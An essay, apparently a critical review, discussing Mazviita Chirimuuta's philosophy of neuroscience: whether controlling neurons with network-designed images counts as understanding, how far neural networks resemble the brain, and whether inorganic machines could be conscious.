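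The network could then predict how a neuron would respond to any image, so the researchers could search for an image with an extreme predicted response. In such a search, a program starts with an arbitrary pattern, calculates how a small change to each pixel would alter the predicted response, makes the changes that raise it, and repeats this many times. The resulting images had abstract shapes and textures and did not look like natural objects.

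The researchers showed the designed images to three macaques with electrodes in their brains. Science News' *An AI used art to control monkeys' brain cells* (2019) reported that at 40 of the 59 recording sites tested, these images produced more firing than any picture of a real object. Responses were typically 39 percent above the site's maximum for real-world images. In a harder test, the researchers tried to excite one neuron while keeping its neighbours quiet. For most neurons, they raised the target's activity with little increase in its neighbours'.

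The network was much worse at predicting how strong these responses would be. MIT News reports that its predictions were about 54 percent accurate for the designed images, against nearly 90 percent for natural ones. Good control is still possible, because raising a response requires less accuracy than predicting its size. Suppose a neuron's best natural image produces 50 spikes per second, and the network predicts 120 for an image it has designed. If the neuron actually produces 70, the experimenters have beaten the natural maximum by 40 percent, even though the prediction was far too high.

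Ren and Bashivan (2024), in *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, examined this weakness further using V4 recordings from three macaques. They counted a site as well predicted if the correlation between predicted and actual responses was above 0.6. With a model based on ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, 85 percent of sites met this threshold for natural objects on natural backgrounds, but only 38 percent did for designed images. Fitting the model to the designed images instead improved its predictions for those images but made it almost useless for natural ones. Across the 38 networks they compared, none of the usual tests of how well a network recognises objects in unfamiliar kinds of picture reliably indicated which would generalise best to the neurons.

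These results are expected of a direct-fit model, which predicts well where it has data and poorly elsewhere. They also pose a problem for defining understanding as control. A model can succeed in one set of conditions and fail in another, so anyone who uses this definition would have to say which conditions count. The Brelands met the same problem when their animals stopped behaving as they had in the laboratory.

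Chirimuuta thinks that Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo in effect redefined understanding as the ability to control a system. Critics had said that the group's earlier networks gave no understanding of the visual system, and the researchers replied that control of the brain was "a practical test of useful, causal 'understanding'". Chirimuuta calls this an operationalist redefinition. An operational definition defines a term by a test for it, as when someone defines intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. Understanding in the ordinary sense happens in a person's mind, but on the new definition anyone who can control a neural system understands it, whether or not anyone grasps how it works.

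The remark fits Chirimuuta's third future, but it is weak evidence that neuroscientists are changing what they mean by "understanding". Control can be evidence of understanding without defining it, as a fever is evidence of an infection. DiCarlo also told MIT News that the model was already useful "whether you understand how the model works or not", which distinguishes usefulness from understanding.

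Chirimuuta's historical argument is stronger. If scientists did redefine understanding in this way, they would be following a respectable empiricist tradition that includes Hempel, who tied understanding to expecting an event. She traces the attitude to the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach, who thought scientific concepts were tools for predicting events and achieving practical results with as little thought as possible. Mach did not ask whether forces and atoms were real. He thought science progressed by ridding itself of metaphysics, and he welcomed calculating machines like Charles Babbage's because they saved mental labour.

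On this view, an ANN that designs its own stimuli is progress because it takes over work that an experimenter and a theorist used to do. Chirimuuta finds this paradoxical, because science would advance by becoming more thoughtless. She argues that anyone dissatisfied with such a science should also question the empiricist principles behind it. She admits that this version of Mach's view is closer to a caricature than an accurate account. This version also fits ANNs imperfectly. Mach wanted scientists to represent the facts compactly, but a network with millions of weights is economical only in that nobody has to think about them.

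The neuroscientist Ida Momennejad offers a different history in a 2026 commentary on Chirimuuta's book. According to Haueis's summary in *Book Symposium on The Brain Abstracted*, Momennejad argues that neuroscience took its ideas about control from philosophers such as Thomas Hobbes and Jeremy Bentham, and that Chirimuuta underestimates how entangled philosophy and science are. Bentham is a plausible source because he judged actions by the balance of pleasure over pain they produced, a quantity to maximise. Momennejad warns that researchers may come to treat models built on optimisation as biological facts, when they are simplifications of a brain that is constantly keeping the body in balance.

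This last point supports Chirimuuta, who makes the same complaint about other models. The historical disagreement may be smaller than it looks, since Chirimuuta's account gives Bacon and Descartes a large part in making control an aim of science. She has published a reply to Momennejad and the other commentators. PhilPeople, an online index of philosophers' work, lists the relationship between science, technology and philosophy as one of the reply's three themes.

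### What successful control is evidence of

One can reject the definition and still think that control is excellent evidence. If two things occur together, a third may be causing both, and the usual way to find out is to change one and see what happens to the other. *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* defends experiments like the one at MIT as a step from correlation to causal evidence, and suggests that researchers could control one brain area with designed images and measure the effect on another. Aaron Batista, a bioengineer who was not involved in the MIT study, called it perhaps the strongest validation so far of using ANNs to understand real neural networks.

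The experiment shows that certain images cause certain neurons to fire, and that the network can find such images even when they are very different from those it was trained on. A model that had only memorised its data could hardly have done this. But the experimenters intervened on the image, so their success is much weaker evidence about what happens between the eye and V4. The same limitation applies to the proposal to control one area and observe another. An image excites V4 only through the eye and earlier visual areas, and it may affect the other area by a route that bypasses V4.

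Researchers can get more understanding from designed images by studying what is in them. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes a search for the images that most and least activate neurons in macaque V4. For many neurons, one coherent set of contours, textures or colours excited the neuron, and a different but equally coherent set suppressed it. Such a neuron may signal where an image lies between two kinds of feature. Someone who knows which features excite and suppress a neuron can predict roughly how it will respond to a new picture without running the network, which is the kind of prediction de Regt's criterion requires.

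This is a good reply to the claim that control and understanding must separate, since the same method of designing images served both. *Synthesizing images to map neural networks to the human brain* applies the method to human subjects, and states in its introduction that comparisons between networks and brains have already improved our understanding of what the visual cortex computes. Chirimuuta would dispute that, because she does not think a successful model shows that the brain computes anything. But she could accept the finding about V4 as a simplified pattern that people can grasp.

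### Intervening without trying to understand

The MIT researchers hoped eventually to use their method in medicine. They planned to extend the model to the inferotemporal cortex, a later visual area that feeds into the amygdala, which helps to process emotions. Bashivan suggested that researchers with a good model of the neurons involved in an emotional disorder could drive those neurons in a way that relieved the disorder.

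Chirimuuta objects to pursuing interventions without even trying to understand the brain, and her objection matters most in a case like this. She quotes the biologist Carl Woese, who warned that a society "is a danger to itself" if it lets biology become an engineering discipline that changes the living world without trying to understand it.

Woese's complaint is about people who do not try to understand, and someone can use a treatment while still investigating how it works. His warning would be too strict if it banned acting before one understands. Doctors would have had to withhold the psychiatric drugs that researchers found by chance, and many patients would have been worse off.

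Researchers also have a practical reason to keep investigating. V4 contains millions of neurons, and the MIT team matched at most 40 of them to the network at a time. When they excited one neuron and kept its neighbours quiet, they could check only the neighbours they were recording from. A treatment that met its target in the same way could have unmeasured effects elsewhere in the brain, and doctors would not know where to look for them without some theory of how brain areas affect one another.

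## What the engineering approach implies for comparing brains and AI

An ANN's success in predicting and controlling V4 neurons can seem to show that the brain works the same way as the network. On this reasoning, the network predicts the neurons because it resembles the visual system, and it resembles the visual system because recognising objects is so hard that there are very few ways to do it, and evolution and engineers found the same one. The brain would therefore perform the network's computations. Since the network manages without living cells, the rest of the brain's biology would be only support, and a machine running the right computations could have any mental capacity that a person has.

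Chirimuuta objects to every step of this argument. Most of her objections show only that neuroscience gives us no good reason to accept it. In chapter 9 of her book, she goes much further and argues that inorganic machines cannot be conscious.

### Do brains and networks share a solution?

Accurate prediction is weak evidence that an artificial neural network (ANN) resembles the brain. Chirimuuta points out that ANNs also predict well in fields such as molecular biology and meteorology, where nobody thinks they resemble their targets. She attributes their accuracy to huge numbers of parameters, massive amounts of data and clever ways to avoid fitting noise.

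The V4 networks are a harder case for her. A weather network predicts weather because its designers trained it on weather data, but the V4 networks had learned to label photographs before anyone compared them with neurons. Some real similarity to the brain is a reasonable explanation for why they also predict how neurons respond. The similarity may be limited, because researchers still needed recordings to match parts of the network to neurons.

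Cao and Yamins attribute the similarity to the difficulty of the task. There are many ways to tell a bright picture from a dark one, but far fewer to recognise a chair from any angle and in any light. They argue that object recognition has so few solutions that researchers can learn about the primate visual system from a network that succeeds at it. They also criticise experiments with simplified tasks, which a network could solve in ways that no brain does. Chirimuuta objects that a simplified task is not always easy, since an animal may struggle to learn a laboratory task unlike anything it does naturally.

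Fabian Sinz and colleagues took the opposite view in 2019. They thought a very large number of networks could probably solve a single task such as labelling the ImageNet photographs, and might use vastly different strategies to do it. Even a difficult task can have more than one solution. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 by examining around 200 million positions a second, which no human player does. Cao and Yamins could reply that a longer list of demands would leave fewer solutions. But labelling photographs is only a small part of what the visual system does. The inferotemporal cortex, for example, also seems to help people remember thousands of pictures.

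The networks' mistakes suggest that they use a different strategy from people. Image-recognition networks tend to go by texture, while people overwhelmingly go by shape, so someone who has never seen a shaved cat will still recognise one. Adding a faint pattern to one photograph of a beagle made no visible difference to people, but led a network to label the dog an ostrich with 99 percent confidence. Ilyas and colleagues found in 2019 that networks make such mistakes because of features that also help them classify new pictures correctly. A network and a person can therefore agree about many photographs for different reasons.

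Geirhos and colleagues did get a network to rely on shape, by training it on images whose texture did not help identify the object. Chirimuuta answers that people rely on shape even though texture is a good guide to the objects around them. She also reports, citing Schrimpf and colleagues, that engineers once improved image recognition by making networks more like the brain, but no longer do. This is awkward for Cao and Yamins's view that hard tasks push networks towards the brain's solution, because on that view we would expect the best networks to be the most brain-like.

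### Literal and analogical interpretations

If a network and a brain area responded alike, the literal interpretation would be that the brain area really performs the model's computation, whether or not anyone studies it. Chirimuuta thinks most neuroscientists hold this view. On her analogical interpretation, the brain is like the model in some way, and the likeness may depend on the researchers' interests and techniques. *Mazviita Chirimuuta, The Brain Abstracted*, a review of her book, summarizes her position as the claim that neuroscience does not literally and directly describe how the brain works, because the brain is too complicated.

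Her main example is David Marr and Shimon Ullman's model of edge detection. The model blurs an image slightly, then applies a formula that picks out abrupt changes in brightness. For a single row of points without the blur, the formula adds the brightness of a point's two neighbours and subtracts twice the point's own brightness. For the row 10, 10, 10, 50, 50, 50, it gives 40 and −40 at the two points beside the edge and 0 at the other interior points. Reversing the row gives −40 and 40. The model therefore responds equally strongly to light and dark edges, but in the cat recordings that Marr and Ullman compared with it, neurons responded more to a light edge than to a dark one.

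Marr left this difference out of his model. Chirimuuta argues that another scientist could just as reasonably have treated it as part of what the neurons do and written a different model. On her view, the neurons and the model share an ideal pattern, like the simple cell. The neurons do respond to edges, but researchers had to average the recordings and decide which features counted. She compares ideal patterns to the types of cloud in nineteenth-century atlases. Real clouds blur into one another, and meteorologists got types such as cumulus and nimbus by leaving out much of the variation.

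Haueis summarises two objections from Zoe Drayson. The first is that a realist can accept very convoluted theories and irregular models, as long as they provide knowledge of a world that exists independently of us. The second is that scientists' practical involvement with the brain may explain how they acquire knowledge without affecting whether that knowledge is true.

Chirimuuta offers a general answer to realists in *Making Things Simple, Making Simple Things*. She argues that scientists succeed by using idealisations that deliberately depart from the truth, so a standard of exact representation cannot explain their success. She calls her alternative "haptic realism", after active touch, because scientists learn about things by handling and shaping them. On this view, the pattern that scientists find by averaging would not exist without the averaging.

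This answers Drayson's second objection for ideal patterns, but not for every finding. Chirimuuta's case against Marr relies on the fact that the cats' neurons responded more to light edges, and she does not treat that fact as a product of his choices. Alexandros Constantinou and colleagues raise a related difficulty. Chirimuuta says scientists interact with real brains made of neurons, but also treats neurons as ideal patterns, and it is not obvious how both can be true.

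Anyone who says that a brain area literally performs one computation has to explain why it does not also perform the countless others that could be read into its activity. If we can label the states of a warming stone however we like, we can interpret them as adding numbers. Philosophers have proposed rules to exclude such cases, but all of them are disputed. Chirimuuta avoids the problem by claiming only that it is useful to model the brain as if it computed. Physicists can likewise model an atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid without having to explain what makes it liquid.

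Danielle Williams argues that people who think the brain computes can avoid the problem too. On some accounts, Haueis explains, a cognitive system computes even though it does not literally do what scientists' models describe. One could also accept that different materials can perform the same computation, but deny that AI has cognition in a strong sense. If Williams is right, the brain may compute even if no current model of it is literally true. In chapter 4, Chirimuuta only declines to infer that the brain is a computer. In chapter 9, she writes that it is not one, and that claim requires a further argument.

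### How engineering methods encourage the literal view

An experimenter could alter thousands of things about a single neuron, including its receptors, proteins and membrane channels, which is too many for anyone to test. Treating the neuron as an information processor helps the experimenter choose what to test, because for some purposes only the total excitation minus the total inhibition matters. A researcher who has set the chemistry aside for years may come to think that it doesn't matter to how the brain works.

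This is Whitehead's fallacy of misplaced concreteness. Chirimuuta compares it to picking the leaves off a tree and declaring only the trunk and branches essential. She thinks the mistake does little harm in everyday research, where someone with a different model may correct it, but more harm in philosophy, where people want to know what minds are. She also cites Georges Canguilhem, a philosopher of biology, who thought biologists were more prone than physicists to over-interpret their models, because a machine that imitates life makes a purely physical explanation of life seem possible.

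Figdor, in *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, asks why leaving things out should make a model very different from the brain. A tourist map leaves out most of a town but still shows correctly how the landmarks are laid out. Chirimuuta replies that artificial neural networks leave out things known to matter for cognition. Their units have no anatomy, they learn only by changing the strength of connections, and they do not model the brain's chemistry. These omissions are a good reason to doubt that a network is a complete account of cognition, but it could still model one part of cognition correctly.

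Her 2017 paper, *Crash Testing an Engineering Framework in Neuroscience*, examines robustness, an engineering concept that fits the brain badly. Engineers call a device robust if it keeps working when something goes wrong, and they can separate what it does from what protects it against faults. For example, an office server might store files on one disk and copies on another. If someone removes the second disk, the server does the same work with less protection.

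A living cell does not divide neatly into signalling and maintenance, because it is constantly maintaining itself. A neuron has to keep replacing the proteins in its membrane, including those that produce its spikes, so the same process repairs the cell and rebuilds the parts it signals with. The engineering concept is still useful for some parts of the body, since people have two kidneys and can live with one. But if a neuroscientist sorts everything a neuron does into signalling and maintenance, the boundary may come from the engineer's concept.

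### The "fixed net"

Chirimuuta makes a similar argument about learning, extending her reply to Lillicrap and Kording that animals, unlike most ANNs, never stop learning. Separate software adjusts an ANN's connections during training, and engineers then discard it. She calls the resulting networks "fixed nets", echoing the philosopher Henri Bergson, who wrote that the intellect tries to catch a moving reality in a net of ready-made concepts. Neural tissue, by contrast, has to keep changing just to keep working, and Chirimuuta thinks the brain's capacity to learn comes from this.

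ANNs have also had trouble learning new tasks without losing old ones. In the worst case, called catastrophic interference, new training completely overwrites what a network learned before. Engineers have tried adding new units for new material, limiting how much existing connections can change, and reactivating old patterns during training. Chirimuuta accepts that such methods may make machines more adaptable, but thinks learning would still be separable from performing in machines, unlike in brains.

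That is too strong as a claim about all machines. Engineers can let a network adjust its connections while it acts, so the separation is a common design choice, not a requirement. Her point about materials is more secure. Manufacturers design a computer's components not to change with use, whatever program they run, but a brain cell cannot avoid changing. Showing that this difference matters for intelligence requires a further argument.

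### Could a machine be conscious?

The modest conclusion is that we cannot infer from the success of ANNs as models of the brain that machines could be conscious. It leaves open whether they could be.

The philosopher David Chalmers argues that conscious machines are possible, using a thought experiment that Susan Schneider also discusses. Suppose surgeons replaced the neurons in someone's brain, one at a time, with silicon parts that responded to every input exactly as the originals had. It seems implausible that the person's consciousness would fade or suddenly go out, since every part would still be doing its old job. The finished silicon brain should therefore be conscious. (Schneider herself prefers to wait and see.)

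Chirimuuta denies that anyone could make the silicon parts. She argues that anything that duplicated a neuron's behaviour precisely enough would have to be very like a neuron. She claims that no inorganic machine will be conscious, given how nature actually works, though she allows that conscious machines are logically possible and does not rule out ones made from living material.

This claim needs several premises that the modest conclusion does not. What neurons do must depend on how they are built, and nonliving materials must be unable to reproduce the relevant structure. Consciousness must also depend on the fine details of what neurons do, so that a rougher imitation would not produce it.

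Figdor doubts that Chirimuuta has established this. She agrees that current models are deficient, but does not see why the laws of nature would prevent anyone from adding what the models lack, such as the contribution of glia, the brain's other main type of cell. Chirimuuta replies that structure and function depend on each other throughout biology. A protein can function only because of its folded shape, and a digital computer reproduces very little of a cell's structure.

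The protein example supports the premise that function depends on structure, but it does not show how much structure consciousness needs. Chirimuuta herself cites findings that neurons can work much as before when their membranes change in composition. Figdor mentions the Hodgkin-Huxley model, a set of equations for how a neuron produces a spike, which captures something real despite leaving out a great deal. She asks which omitted biological features matter for consciousness, and why. Chirimuuta admits that her training in visual neuroscience did not prepare her to say where to start looking. She compares researchers to someone who looks for lost keys only under a streetlight. Computational models give researchers their best view so far, but she thinks the answer probably lies outside what those models show.

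In the same exchange she seems to narrow her claim. She maintains it for standard digital computers, but says it is an open question how far neuromorphic hardware, which imitates neurons more closely, could go. She bets "not all the way", which is reasonable but weaker than saying that the laws of nature rule out consciousness in every inorganic machine.

Zed Adams and Jake Browning distinguish two ways of arguing that only living things have minds. One is that biology is too messy to copy, because chemical processes inside neurons affect attention and action in ways that digital systems cannot separate out and emulate. The other is that biology is too neat, because brains use far less energy than the best computers. Adams and Browning ask which argument Chirimuuta endorses, and whether the two are compatible. In her replies to Figdor, she relies on messiness, pointing to the brain's chemistry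 and its many levels of communication. Energy efficiency would not establish her conclusion anyway, because needing far more power than the brain's roughly 20 watts would not stop a computer from doing what a brain does.

Chirimuuta also argues that computational models have to leave out consciousness. People can recognise an object within a tenth of a second, and they consciously see it. She assumes that a network can match their answers without consciously seeing anything. Computational models explain recognition by what brains and these networks have in common, so they can't account for the conscious seeing. Figdor replies that nobody builds the networks to explain experience, so its absence is not a gap in the model. Chirimuuta answers that some enthusiasts expect larger networks to become conscious, and then to help explain consciousness. Either way, this argument cannot show that machines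 lack consciousness. As Chirimuuta acknowledges in her book, a machine might be conscious even if nobody could explain its consciousness in computational terms.

### Which arguments depend on AI's failures?

Chirimuuta's evidence of what AI cannot do dates from 2023 or earlier. She wrote that artificial neural networks had failed to apply what they had learned to fundamentally new situations, and suggested that people's ability to do so might come from features of the brain that computers lack. She compared AI enthusiasts to imaginary Victorians who see a locomotive pull more than a horse can and expect later models to jump fences.

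Machines have since become much better at novel problems. ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI system in game-like environments whose rules it has to work out by acting in them. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1 percent. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). AI has also produced new mathematics. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP...* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes two standard assumptions about how fast a computer can solve certain problems, including finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. An internal Anthropic model produced the proof, and the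 two researchers simplified and strengthened it.

These results undermine the argument that machines cannot handle novelty because they lack the brain's biology. They also weaken the fixed-net argument as a claim about behaviour. A model can learn the rules of a game without changing its connection strengths, by recording what it has tried and using that record to choose its next move. But ARC-AGI-3 does not test whether a system can keep learning skills for years without losing old ones, so it does not settle the question of catastrophic interference.

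Chirimuuta objects to inferring from an AI system's performance that it resembles the brain. Her objection does not depend on AI's failures, and recent progress may strengthen it. If machines built very differently from brains can do many of the things people do, similar performance is poor evidence of a similar mechanism. The same progress makes it harder to argue that those abilities require living cells. It leaves her argument about consciousness largely unaffected, because we cannot tell from a high score whether a system is conscious.

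Chirimuuta discussed understanding and the body in *Abstraction & Idealization*, a January 2026 interview with the programme Machine Learning Street Talk. According to the programme's description, she argues that human cognition is bound up with sensing, moving and being alive in ways that cannot simply be abstracted away. The interview also covers whether a language model without a body can truly understand. Drawing on Martin Heidegger, she discusses the idea that people who dream of escaping their physical limits through technology may misunderstand what it is to be a knower.

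The interview came before ARC-AGI-3, but higher scores would probably not change her mind. In her book, understanding is something creatures do as they act in the world and make sense of it, and she holds that ANNs cannot do this because they are not alive. This comes close to making life part of the definition of understanding. If life is part of the definition, no test result could show that a machine understands, but we could also infer very little about what machines will be able to do from their lack of understanding.
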